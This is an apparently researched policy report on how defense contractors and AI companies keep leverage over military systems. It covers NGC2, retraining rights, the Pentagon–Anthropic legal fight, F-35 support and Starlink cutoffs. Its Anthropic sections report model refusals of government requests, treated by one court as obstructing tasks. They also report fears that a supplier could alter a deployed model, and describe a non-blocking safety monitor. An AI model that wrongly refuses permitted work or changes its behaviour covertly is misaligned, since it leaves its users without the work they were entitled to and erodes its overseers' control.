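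The Army is combining Foundry and Lattice in Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), its program to put battlefield information on one network. *Army Modernization* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, divides NGC2 into four layers: applications, data, computing infrastructure, and the radios and satellite links that move information. In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead the data layer, with Foundry as the layer's cloud portion, according to *Anduril, Palantir Help US Army Achieve Data Baseline For NGC2 Modernization* (Bennet, 2026).

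In October, Anduril announced a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years to extend that layer to more units (Lawrence, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*, 2026). The first $162.8 million mostly covers I Corps, a headquarters that directs four Army divisions in the Pacific.

The Army requested $140 million for NGC2's data layer in fiscal 2026, about 4 percent of the $3.3 billion it wanted for all four layers. But the applications depend on that layer, so its supplier is harder to remove than any one of the nine companies that won $93.6 million in application contracts (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*).

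Anduril agrees that "no single company should control every element" of the Army's command software, NGC2, and argues that a common data layer lets the Army add other companies' products without rebuilding everything underneath. That is probably true of applications, but a company can still have a lot of control by maintaining the one element that the others depend on. At a test in the Mojave Desert in July, for example, soldiers had new drones that nobody had yet connected to NGC2. The order in which engineers connect such products could decide which manufacturers' drones are useful to a commander.

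### What a contractor keeps after delivery

A contractor can keep influence over a finished system in at least six ways.

| What the contractor keeps | What it lets the contractor do | Closest of the four powers |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Change the platform, or decline a change the military wants | Modify |
| Rights in technical data | Remain the only company able to repair or upgrade the system | Modify, and over time stop |
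| Data models and trained AI models | Determine how reports become objects on a map, and who can retrain the AI | Configure, modify |
| Updates | Change how the software behaves, or leave flaws unrepaired | Modify, stop |
| Engineers stationed with units | Adjust applications and settings for a commander | Configure |
| Hosting | Slow or cut the service | Stop |

The Pentagon learned about rights to technical data from buying aircraft. According to Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, an article for business lawyers, the Pentagon usually seeks rights to the information it needs to operate, maintain and install equipment and to train users, but those rights don't usually cover upgrades. The original manufacturer then tends to get the upgrade work.

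In 2006, GAO found that missing data rights had limited the military's plans for maintaining the C-17 and F-22 aircraft, among others. The Air Force wanted government depots to be able to repair the C-17 in a national emergency, but it lacked the rights it needed, and some suppliers refused to provide the data. The same gap in a software contract causes trouble much sooner, because software can change every few weeks, while a transport plane's design may change little in a decade.

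Anduril told reporters it was releasing NGC2 in repeated steps instead of waiting for a perfect system, according to Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025). This gets fixes to soldiers faster but leaves inspectors less time. If a company issues an update every two weeks and the Army needs three weeks to examine one, the Army must either skip some checks or fall behind. Anduril's data layer also includes the tools that install the software, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline*.

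Engineers stationed with military units give their company influence that commanders often want it to have. Anduril's team with the 4th Infantry Division and Lockheed Martin's with the 25th tailor applications and algorithms to commanders' requests. A commander can send these engineers away, but would then have to find someone else to make the changes.

A contractor can stop a system most directly when it hosts that system. Trope notes that if the military buys an AI model as a service, the government may be unable to do anything to the model directly unless the contract gives it access. Foreign customers and forces that depend on Starlink for communications can be even more exposed.

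American law limits how a contractor can use this power. Under the Pentagon's standard purchasing rules, a company must keep working during a contract dispute, and stopping would damage the performance record that officials consult before awarding new work. But the Army awarded the first NGC2 prototypes through "other transaction" agreements, which the main federal purchasing rules don't govern, so the companies were contractually bound to keep working during a dispute only if their agreements required it.

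### Who may retrain the model?

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns during training, and anyone who wants to retrain the model needs them. In August 2025, the Pentagon published a guide to buying rights in AI systems. Trope counted nine references to retraining in its 15 pages, but found that the guide didn't settle whether the developer, the government, or a competitor hired by the government would do it.

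Who may retrain a model could matter within days in a war. Suppose an enemy starts covering its missile launchers with new netting, and the model's detection rate falls from 80 to 30 percent. If the government holds the weights and has the computers and staff, it can start retraining the model that night. If only the developer may retrain it, the developer's staff and schedule determine how long commanders go without seeing most of the launchers.

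Developers have reasons to refuse to grant retraining rights. The weights are often their most valuable property, and a rival hired to retrain a model would learn a lot about it. Retraining can also change what a model is for. Trope gives the example of a model designed only for aerial reconnaissance that someone adapts to pick targets for an armed drone, despite limits the developer thought were in the contract. He expects some companies to charge a large premium for retraining rights and others not to bid.

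### Agreements capped at $10 billion and $20 billion

In July 2025, the U.S. Army merged 75 contracts involving Palantir into one agreement that lasts up to 10 years and lets the Army and other defense agencies buy up to $10 billion of the company's products (U.S. Army, 2025). In March 2026, it made a similar agreement with Anduril to replace more than 120 separate procurement actions. That agreement also lasts up to 10 years and has a ceiling of $20 billion (U.S. Army, 2026).

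A ceiling is the most the Army may order. The Army said in both announcements that it had not committed the full amount. "There's no money attached to it," Anduril's president, Matthew Steckman, said, according to the Observer.

| Contract | Ceiling | Amount ordered or committed |
|---|---|---|
| Palantir's Army agreement | $10 billion | $414.1 million by one count |
| Anduril's Army agreement | $20 billion | $87.7 million in the first order |
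| Anduril's NGC2 contract | $1.8 billion | $162.8 million for the base period |

The Palantir figure comes from Federal Compass' *Consolidated Enterprise Agreement for Palantir USG Inc's Commercial Solutions*, a page of contract data. HigherGov, a similar service, lists only $13.8 million, perhaps because its record dates from August 2025, a few weeks after the award. By either figure, the Army had committed less than 5 percent of the ceiling.

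The Pentagon's separate contract for Maven started in May 2024 with a ceiling of $480 million over five years. A year later, officials raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion because they expected more demand, according to DefenseScoop.

The agreements can still encourage dependence. The Army has already negotiated the prices and terms, which saves weeks of work on each order, and it gets bigger discounts as it buys more. An officer who needs software before a deployment therefore has good reasons to choose a company with an existing agreement, even if a rival's product is slightly better. Palantir was the only bidder for its agreement, according to the Pentagon notice that HigherGov reproduces.

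The Army says the Anduril agreement won't replace competition for future programs. Palantir had to compete for at least one recent award, $48.1 million for ammunition-management software, in a three-phase contest that took six weeks.

### The September 2025 security memo

On September 5, 2025, about two months after Anduril won a $100 million contract for an NGC2 prototype, the Army official responsible for deciding whether it was secure enough to use called it a "very high risk" in an internal memo. "We cannot control who sees what," the official, Gabriele Chiulli, wrote, according to a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025). He added that the Army could neither see what users were doing nor verify that the software was secure.

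Any authorized user could open all applications and data, whatever their clearance or job, and the system kept no log of what they did. The prototype also ran third-party applications that the Army had not checked for security. One had 25 high-severity flaws, and three others each had over 200 flaws that the Army still needed to assess. Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* quotes Chiulli describing a "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight."

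These flaws weakened the power to configure, because the permissions an administrator sets have no effect if every account can open everything. Without logs, it would also have been hard to identify an insider who misused the system.

Anduril replied that the memo was an "outdated snapshot" and that the company had already dealt with the concerns as part of normal development. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. That could be true, since the coding flaws Chiulli counted were in other companies' applications, but the open access and missing logs affected the whole prototype. It's unclear which company's component caused those problems.

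Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said his staff had helped the program office and the supplier rank the problems and "put mitigations in place" (Collins, 2025, *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*). According to a summary on the news aggregator Particle.news, a weak source, he also said that the companies had fixed most problems within days or weeks and that one application still needed work.

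There is some evidence of lasting change. By August 2026, every new application had to pass code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers could use it, an Army official said in Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Army Cyber Command had also assessed the system's defenses during a year of tests. But the Army has not published a follow-up that addresses each of Chiulli's findings, and after tests in early 2026 its evaluators still listed a vulnerability review as future work.

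The episode also shows that the Army had its own way to object, since Chiulli could find the flaws, put them in writing and press for repairs. Within a year, the Army had made Anduril the lead for its whole data layer. Chiulli also spoke in favor of such company-wide contracts when the Army announced its agreement with Anduril. This could mean that oversight worked quickly, or that the Army had already decided to continue. It would help to know what the Army would have done if Anduril had refused to add logs. The companies say they cooperated, and if so, the episode can't show that.

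### Executives in uniform

In June 2025, the Army swore in four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief. Their unit, Detachment 201, advises Army leaders. It added three members in June 2026, including the chief technology officer of the internet company Cloudflare, as Sampson reports in *US Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into innovation unit* (2026).

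Members keep their civilian jobs and serve about 120 hours a year, according to Computer Weekly. Advising the Army doesn't give them any of the four powers, but it could let them influence which systems the Army wants.

The Army's defenders argue that it needs people who have built large software systems, and that few of them would quit their jobs to enlist. The Army says it has limited the risk. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2026) that members must recuse themselves from matters that affect their financial interests, disclose their finances and take annual ethics training. Another official said that Sankar can't work on AI programs as a reservist and has instead helped manage talent. The rules may have tightened since the unit's first month, when an article ran under the headline *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025).

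Critics object to the rank as well as the business ties. An officer usually needs 15 to 20 years to become a lieutenant colonel, according to El País' *Destacamento 201, la unidad del Ejército de EE UU* (2026). Shannon Szukala, a security analyst and Iraq veteran, argued that making the executives officers instead of technical advisers harmed the military's ethical integrity and public trust. Ángel Gómez de Ágreda, a retired Spanish colonel, however, thought a lower rank would have made it harder for them to talk directly with commanders.

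Recusal from contracts doesn't fully remove the conflict of interest. The Army said the first group had advised on strategies for autonomous systems and counter-drone technology. Suppose an adviser persuades the Army that every drone should report to one shared data platform. Contracting officers could then run a fair competition for that platform, but only three companies, including the adviser's, would have a suitable product.

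There is no public evidence that this has happened. A list of which member advised on which topic would let outsiders check whether the recusals cover the right subjects.

### Who answers for the software?

Palantir presents itself as a software supplier whose customers own their data and decide how to use it. The company referred all of DefenseScoop's questions about Maven to the Pentagon. Anduril's chief executive has likewise said the operator makes the final decision to attack.

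A democratic argument for this position is that voters can remove a president but not a company's board. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, made a similar point during the department's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, saying that one private company can't hold the military's rules and policies.

Toh and Mullins reply that the military mostly rents its AI, and so has limited ability to oversee the models and data that guide its decisions. Suppose the software treats any two reports within 100 meters and ten minutes of each other as sightings of the same vehicle. A drone identifies a missile launcher, the launcher drives off, and eight minutes later a delivery van parks nearby. The van appears on the map as the launcher. If an officer then decides to strike it, the error comes from a rule that a programmer chose.

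Software written by soldiers would contain such rules too, but a general could order the soldiers to change a rule by morning. A general can ask a contractor only for what the contract covers. If the contractor refuses to change a rule, the general's superiors can accept it, pay for a change or find another supplier. The companies' leverage therefore depends on whether the military could realistically replace them.

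### How hard would it be to replace a contractor?

Maven continued after losing a major contractor. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested the company's work on it. Google probably had no right to cancel its contract, in Trope's view, but it didn't seek another one. Palantir took over the work, and Microsoft, Amazon and the computer-vision company Clarifai also joined the project.

This precedent is weaker than it looks, because Maven was then a young project for analyzing drone video and few commanders depended on it. Google's contract also isn't public, so it is unclear whether the government kept the trained models and labeled images or had to start again. No public record shows the Pentagon and a Maven contractor fighting over rights to such models or images. Even if the department had to start again, its own drones had recorded the video, so it could have paid someone to relabel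 it, though that would have taken time.

More recently, the Army paid both Anduril and Lockheed to build data layers for nearly a year, then picked Anduril's, and the division using Lockheed's began moving to the common version. The Army could switch because a working alternative existed and only one division had to change. It tentatively plans to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of 2032, and would then have no second system in use to fall back on.

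Maven would be harder to replace today than in 2018. Every combatant command uses it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Rebuilding its data connections would take longer than retraining its 100,000 users, since the Army's planned operator course takes only eight hours. Central Command's version used 179 data sources in 2024. If two engineers needed a month to reconnect each one, that command alone would need about 30 engineer-years of work. Security approval could take up to another 18 months, and the Pentagon would have to pay for both platforms until the new one worked. A patient government could make the switch in two or three years of peace but would be unlikely to try during a war.

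The Army also can't easily compare the cost of keeping a contractor with the cost of switching to another. It told GAO that equipping one division with NGC2 costs over $1 billion, including hardware and licenses, but it had not estimated the program's lifetime cost. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendation to produce an estimate. The Army has also ordered its programs to use modular, standards-based interfaces, which could make switching cheaper (Edwards 2026, *Driscoll Issues Army Directive on Modular System Interfaces*).

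While switching suppliers is expensive, a supplier can often get its way without threatening to cut off service. Suppose Palantir raised its prices by 20 percent on the $1.5 billion the Pentagon wants to spend on expanding Maven in fiscal 2027. The Pentagon would probably pay the extra $300 million a year, because running two platforms for two years during a switch would cost far more. It might accept a badly designed ranking rule for the same reason.

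## Can an AI company decide how the military uses its model?

An AI company can decide whether to sell the military a model, what the contract forbids, and which requests it trains the model to refuse. It has much less control once the military has installed the model on a classified network. In 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, fought over this in two federal courts, and Anthropic won in one and lost in the other.

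### Contracts, refusals and updates

A supplier can restrict a model's use through its contract, through refusals trained into the model, and through its control of future versions.

A contract legally binds the military, but the company may never learn of a violation. In her August 2026 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called Anthropic's usage policy for defense work a "purely contractual limit." According to the order, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy and could not directly see how the department used Claude.

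Anthropic trains Claude to decline some tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons, and to follow a written "constitution" of principles, according to the D.C. Circuit's ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Because this training shapes the model's weights, the refusals remain even when the model runs on a network cut off from the outside world. To avoid them, the military would have to replace the model or retrain it, which requires having the weights and the right to change them.

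A company also controls how it trains the next version and can decline to supply one, but it can't necessarily change a version the military already has. Lin found that a deployed Claude model is static and that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it. Updating it requires training a replacement, and cloud providers and the department test each replacement before approving it for operations.

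For commercial customers, Anthropic also runs live safeguards that can sometimes intervene when they detect harmful activity. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has only a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. The monitor can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

Even if a contract bars the military from using a model to choose targets for autonomous weapons, an officer could still connect it to a drone launcher. The model may well comply, and the company may never find out. The same model will probably refuse to give the officer a nerve agent recipe, even if the contract allows the request. If the company then offers a stricter version of the model, the department can keep the old one but will gradually fall behind forces with newer models.

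### From "any lawful use" to exclusion

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. In July 2025, the Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, the two sides discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil portal. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses."

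Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions. It kept a ban on lethal autonomous warfare, because it thought Claude was not reliable enough, and a ban on mass surveillance of Americans, because it thought existing law did not account for what AI makes possible. Its policy already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations.

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, kept exchanging draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

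Two incidents made the argument worse. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to either ban. He called this a demand for an "approval role in the operational decision chain." In the second incident, an Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), an article on the partisan conservative site RedState, says that media reports in the court record identified the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Amodei later told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

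Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities," and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it. A government order could remove a contract term immediately, but engineers would have to work to remove a refusal trained into the model.

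At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phaseout for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced the designation a little over an hour later and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. He signed formal determinations under two laws on March 3. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

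### Getting Claude out of Maven

On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days, until September 1, to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems, including the Maven Smart System, where Palantir had integrated Claude. The department had just labeled Anthropic a security risk, but it kept relying on the company because it was fighting Iran at the time.

Switching models means adjusting and retesting the tools built for the old one. Suppose Maven contained 200 tools whose instructions engineers had written and tested for Claude. If each tool took two engineers three days to adjust and retest for another model, the job would need 1,200 engineer-days, or 12 weeks for a team of 20 working five days a week. During that time, the new model's summaries might leave out details that officers had come to expect.

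Contractors had a similar problem. Trade associations told Lin's court that companies were struggling with Anthropic-assisted work already built into products they sold the government, and that some would have to reengineer those products. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* notes that it is unclear whether the ban covers a contractor's accounting or personnel software that runs on Claude.

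The work apparently continued past the deadline. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), published on September 26, said the appeals ruling let the Pentagon "continue to remove" Claude. It is unclear whether Maven still used Claude by then. According to news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, began deploying Anthropic's newer Mythos model in April.

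### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had used two laws, and challenges to his use of each belong in a different court. Lin considered his use of a 2010 law, and the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, considered his use of a broader 2018 law.

| Question | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 (2–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a "supply chain risk"? | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
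| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Can Anthropic alter Claude? | Not after deployment | Yes, through training and possibly updates |
| Why did the Pentagon exclude Anthropic? | To punish its public criticism | Because it refused a contract term |
| Did the Pentagon have to hear Anthropic first? | Yes | No, a hearing afterward was enough |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

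In a memo dated March 2, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations." The government gave up this claim in both cases. Before Lin, it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and that Hegseth had no legal basis for barring contractors from all business with Anthropic. In the appeals case, it abandoned the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

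Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority, did not rely on that claim. According to RedState, he reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude every time it trains the model to refuse something, and he called this a "certainty" rather than a risk. He had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but thought them irrelevant under the 2018 law.

The majority also pointed to cases in which Claude had refused government users' requests. In the one Lin examined, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem. Lin saw Anthropic's help as routine customer service, while the majority saw the refusals as evidence that training can stop a government task, and both can be right.

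The judges also differed over future versions. Lin considered them no emergency because the department decides when to deploy a new model and can test it first. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao, who joined Katsas, called the technology "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Testing catches common refusals more easily than rare ones. If a new model wrongly refuses one in every 10,000 requests of a certain kind, a team that tries 2,000 of them has about an 82 percent chance of seeing no refusals. The risk of missing rare refusals is a reasonable concern about Claude, but it applies equally to any replacement.

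Katsas said he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about motive under the narrower law. But the difference between the laws doesn't fully explain why the courts disagreed. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment, while the D.C. Circuit found no link between the speech and the government's action. Lin relied partly on a filing in which the government expressed concern that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever its contract said. She concluded from this that signing would not have spared Anthropic punishment. If she is right, the contract dispute can't fully explain the designation.

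Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, appointed by President George H. W. Bush, dissented. She argued that "otherwise manipulate" in the 2018 law should cover only subversive or deceptive conduct because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function." She warned that under the majority's reading, the government could designate any contractor that openly enforces a lawful restriction the government dislikes.

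Lawyers writing in National Law Review argue that the ruling could reach even further, covering a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying or one that can push updates. Many of the Pentagon's suppliers can do at least one of these things, so the ruling lets the government threaten companies when it would otherwise have to bargain with them over their power to stop or modify a system.

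### The request for a rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that presumptively applies to every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. A week later, 17 former national security officials filed a brief supporting the request. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reported their warning that developers would stop adopting safeguards if any safeguard the department disliked could lead to a designation.

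The administration opposed the petition on November 18, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have ruled on the petition by early December.

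Until it does, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for the department. The ruling doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the government. Even if Anthropic wins completely, the Pentagon won't have to buy Claude, because Lin also found that the department is free to choose its AI supplier.

### Who should set the limits?

The government's case starts with accountability. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. It adds that a supplier that can withhold, alter or attach conditions to a critical technology creates an operational risk, even if the supplier never intends sabotage.

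A contract term can delay a military decision even if the company can't enforce it. Suppose 40 attack drones, a few of them with crewed aircraft nearby, are four minutes from a base. Officers want a model to assign interceptors without waiting for a person to approve each shot. Someone asks whether this is lethal autonomous warfare, which the contract forbids, and the base's lawyer isn't sure. Answering the question may take two of the four minutes. The problem is worse if a headquarters uses models from five suppliers, each with its own definition of a forbidden weapon.

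Anthropic replies that a company may decline to sell something for a use it considers unsafe or wrong. It knows how its model fails, perhaps better than a customer does, and Amodei told Michael that the limits came from that knowledge and not from second-guessing military operations. He also said publicly that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions." A ban announced in advance differs from a veto over each operation, because the department can plan around the ban or buy elsewhere. The telephone exceptions Michael described would have made the ban more like a veto, since officers would have been asking a company for permission during an operation.

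"Any lawful use" is also less of a limit than it sounds. Government lawyers usually make the first judgment about what is lawful, often in secret, and the law may not cover what the technology can now do. For example, an agency might lawfully buy location records, shopping histories and public posts separately, and a model could combine them into a profile of every adult in a city. There may be no law that clearly prohibits this, because nobody could have done it by hand.

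The Pentagon has said it does not want mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the Pentagon and the company disagreed less about what the military should do than about who could later change those limits.

Elected officials can decide how to fight and a company can decide what to sell them, as long as either side can walk away. These two principles conflict if the military can't do without one supplier, or if the government punishes a company for refusing. Anthropic could afford to refuse a contract worth up to $200 million over two years, which a smaller company would probably have signed. But it told Lin's court that the full set of sanctions could cost it multiple billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

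### Google left, and Maven grew

Google's withdrawal from the Pentagon's Project Maven after employee protests in 2018 shows how little a supplier may change by leaving. Google declined to renew its contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. Other companies took over the work and Maven kept growing, so the Pentagon didn't need to punish Google or persuade it to stay. In 2025, Google dropped its pledge on weapons.

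Google kept its engineers off the project for a while, which may have been all that many of the protesters wanted. But a company that leaves a project loses its say over the terms. It can limit the military's choices only if its rivals refuse too, or if its model is so much better that commanders would miss it. The second condition may explain why the Pentagon fought Anthropic harder than it had fought Google, and why parts of the government stayed interested in Mythos.

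### What the replacements accepted

OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. OpenAI says its contract allows all lawful purposes but also addresses both of Anthropic's concerns. The published wording bars using OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

That restriction is weaker than Anthropic's ban, which would have applied even if the department changed its policy. The department can loosen this restriction by changing that policy, which already doesn't require a person to approve each attack.

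OpenAI, however, may have kept more technical control. It has said it runs its models for the department from the cloud and controls its own safety software. If that is accurate, OpenAI could block some requests as they arrive, which Anthropic could not do with Claude Gov. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei dismissed the reported "safety layer" as "safety theater," according to Lin's order. He was writing about a rival on the day Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business, and outsiders can't inspect the software to check his claim.

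Less is public about the other suppliers' contracts. Hegseth told Amodei that many other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. His January directive also applies to those vendors' contracts, which should therefore contain the same "any lawful use" clause. A supplier that accepts the clause can still train its model to refuse some requests, but after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the Pentagon could treat those refusals as grounds for excluding that supplier too.

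## What can supplier states and foreign companies switch off or withhold?

A supplier can cut a satellite link or an intelligence feed within minutes, while an air force that loses its spare parts and software updates may keep flying for months. Either cutoff can leave a state unable to use its forces, but it rarely lets the supplier choose their targets.

### From seconds to months

How soon a cutoff takes effect depends mostly on whether the user already has what it needs. An army keeps its tanks after a quarrel with the country that built them. But Averre (2026) points out in *How Ukraine is using SpaceX to escape Elon Musk* that a satellite connection is a service its owner provides continuously and can change at any time.

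| What the supplier withholds | When the force starts to weaken | What delays the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite link | Seconds | A second network, ordinary radio, fiber-optic cable |
| Live warnings and target coordinates | Minutes to days | The force's own sensors, other allies, targets already on file |
| Cloud hosting | Hours | Copies of the data elsewhere |
| Mission data, which tell an aircraft what enemy radars look like | Weeks | Programmers who can write the files at home |
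| Software updates | Months | A stable version with few serious flaws |
| Spare parts | Months | Stockpiles, parts stripped from grounded aircraft |

These times are rough estimates and depend heavily on preparation. An air force with a two-year stock of parts might barely notice the first year of an embargo, while one that orders parts as needed could have jets grounded within weeks.

A hidden command that disabled a weapon remotely would take effect as quickly as the loss of a satellite link, and it would be worse for the user because a backup network wouldn't help.

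### The F-35 and the "kill switch"

The best-known fear of a hidden shutoff concerns the F-35, an American stealth fighter that 20 countries have signed up for. In early 2025, a rumor spread that Washington could remotely disable exported jets. It apparently began on social media, according to *There Is No Kill Switch Pentagon Denies F35 Rumours*, published on the website of Lockheed Martin, the jet's manufacturer.

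The Pentagon's F-35 office said on March 18 that "there is no kill switch" in the jet, shortly after two allies said they were reconsidering their future fighter purchases (Breaking Defense, 2025). Lockheed Martin also cited defense officials in Belgium and Switzerland who denied that anyone could disable the jets remotely, according to 112.ua's *The Entire F-35 is One Big Switch*.

No public evidence contradicts these denials, but outsiders can't easily test them. Ken Munro of the security firm Pen Test Partners noted that independent researchers can't examine an F-35 because only governments can buy one, according to Thubron (2026) in *Dutch defense chief claims F-35 could be "jailbroken like an iPhone"*. The jet's source code also reportedly exceeds eight million lines.

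The denials also don't address the larger problem, which is that a supplier can cut off support. TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* argued that this would have the same result as a kill switch, "maybe not instantly, but soon enough."

Support for the F-35 includes a logistics network called ALIS and its successor, ODIN. The network handles spare parts, maintenance, software updates and mission planning, and it processes each jet's data after every flight, according to Business Standard's *Dutch official's 'jailbreak' remark on US F-35 fighter jet sparks fears*. A country without access would need another way to track parts and faults on a very complex aircraft.

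The jet also needs mission data files, which describe enemy radars, missile launchers and other threats. US Air Force units create and manage these files, according to Dagens' *Netherlands says it could 'unlock' an F-35 like an iPhone*. An old file can be good enough for months and then become dangerous in a day, for example if an enemy missile battery starts using a radar signal that isn't in the file. The jet would still fly, but it might label the signal as unknown or as something harmless, and the pilot might fly into range.

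Losing spare parts would shrink the fleet more predictably. Suppose an air force has 40 F-35s, 28 of them ready to fly, and loses a tenth of its ready jets each month. It would have about 15 ready jets after six months and eight after a year. Flying less would slow the decline, but pilots would then lose practice.

Israel is the most independent F-35 operator. Most users have no right to modify the software, according to Gazeta Prawna's *Minister obrony mówi wprost*, a Polish article that cites TWZ. Israel negotiated the right to add its own software to its version, the F-35I, and to do heavy maintenance at home. In a cutoff, it could probably keep its jets flying longer than other operators could, but not indefinitely, because it still needs engines and many other parts from the United States.

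In February 2026, Gijs Tuinman, the Dutch state secretary for defense, said that users could "jailbreak" an F-35 like an iPhone, meaning they could make it accept software without American approval. He didn't explain how, and there is no sign that anyone has done it. Even if it worked, the Dutch would still need parts, and Washington would have a good reason to stop supplying them.

### Starlink at Kherson

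SpaceX's Starlink is a satellite internet network with more than 11,000 satellites. Ukrainian forces have depended on it since 2022, mainly for communications and data.

In September 2022, SpaceX founder Elon Musk reportedly told a senior engineer to cut Starlink coverage near Beryslav, in the Kherson region, where Ukrainian troops were trying to encircle Russian forces. The account comes from unnamed sources in a Reuters investigation, summarized in The Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*. Engineers in California deactivated at least 100 terminals, and drones and artillery units lost their links, according to Brovko, in *Reuters*. The encirclement failed, though Ukraine later retook the town. Ukrainian officials called the Pentagon during the outage and got little explanation, according to the Reuters text in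 Daily Asian Age (2025).

People often confuse this with an episode near Crimea that same month. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had ordered coverage there disabled. Isaacson later corrected this, saying that coverage had never been on and that Musk had refused a Ukrainian request to activate it. Refusing to extend a service is easier to justify than withdrawing one during an attack, because soldiers can plan around a gap they know about.

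SpaceX has also restricted the network at Ukraine's request. In early 2026, Russian forces began fitting large numbers of their drones with Starlink terminals, and Ukraine's defense ministry asked Musk for help. Within a week, SpaceX was disconnecting any terminal in Ukraine that moved faster than 72 km/h (45 mph), according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Starlink* (2026), a Greek article based on Ukrainian reporting.

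### The speed cap of October 2026

By October 2026, Ukraine's faster drones relied on Starshield, SpaceX's more secure service for governments and militaries. Pilots used it to ram interceptor drones into Russian attack drones and to strike targets up to 125 miles behind the front, according to Cook's *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (2026).

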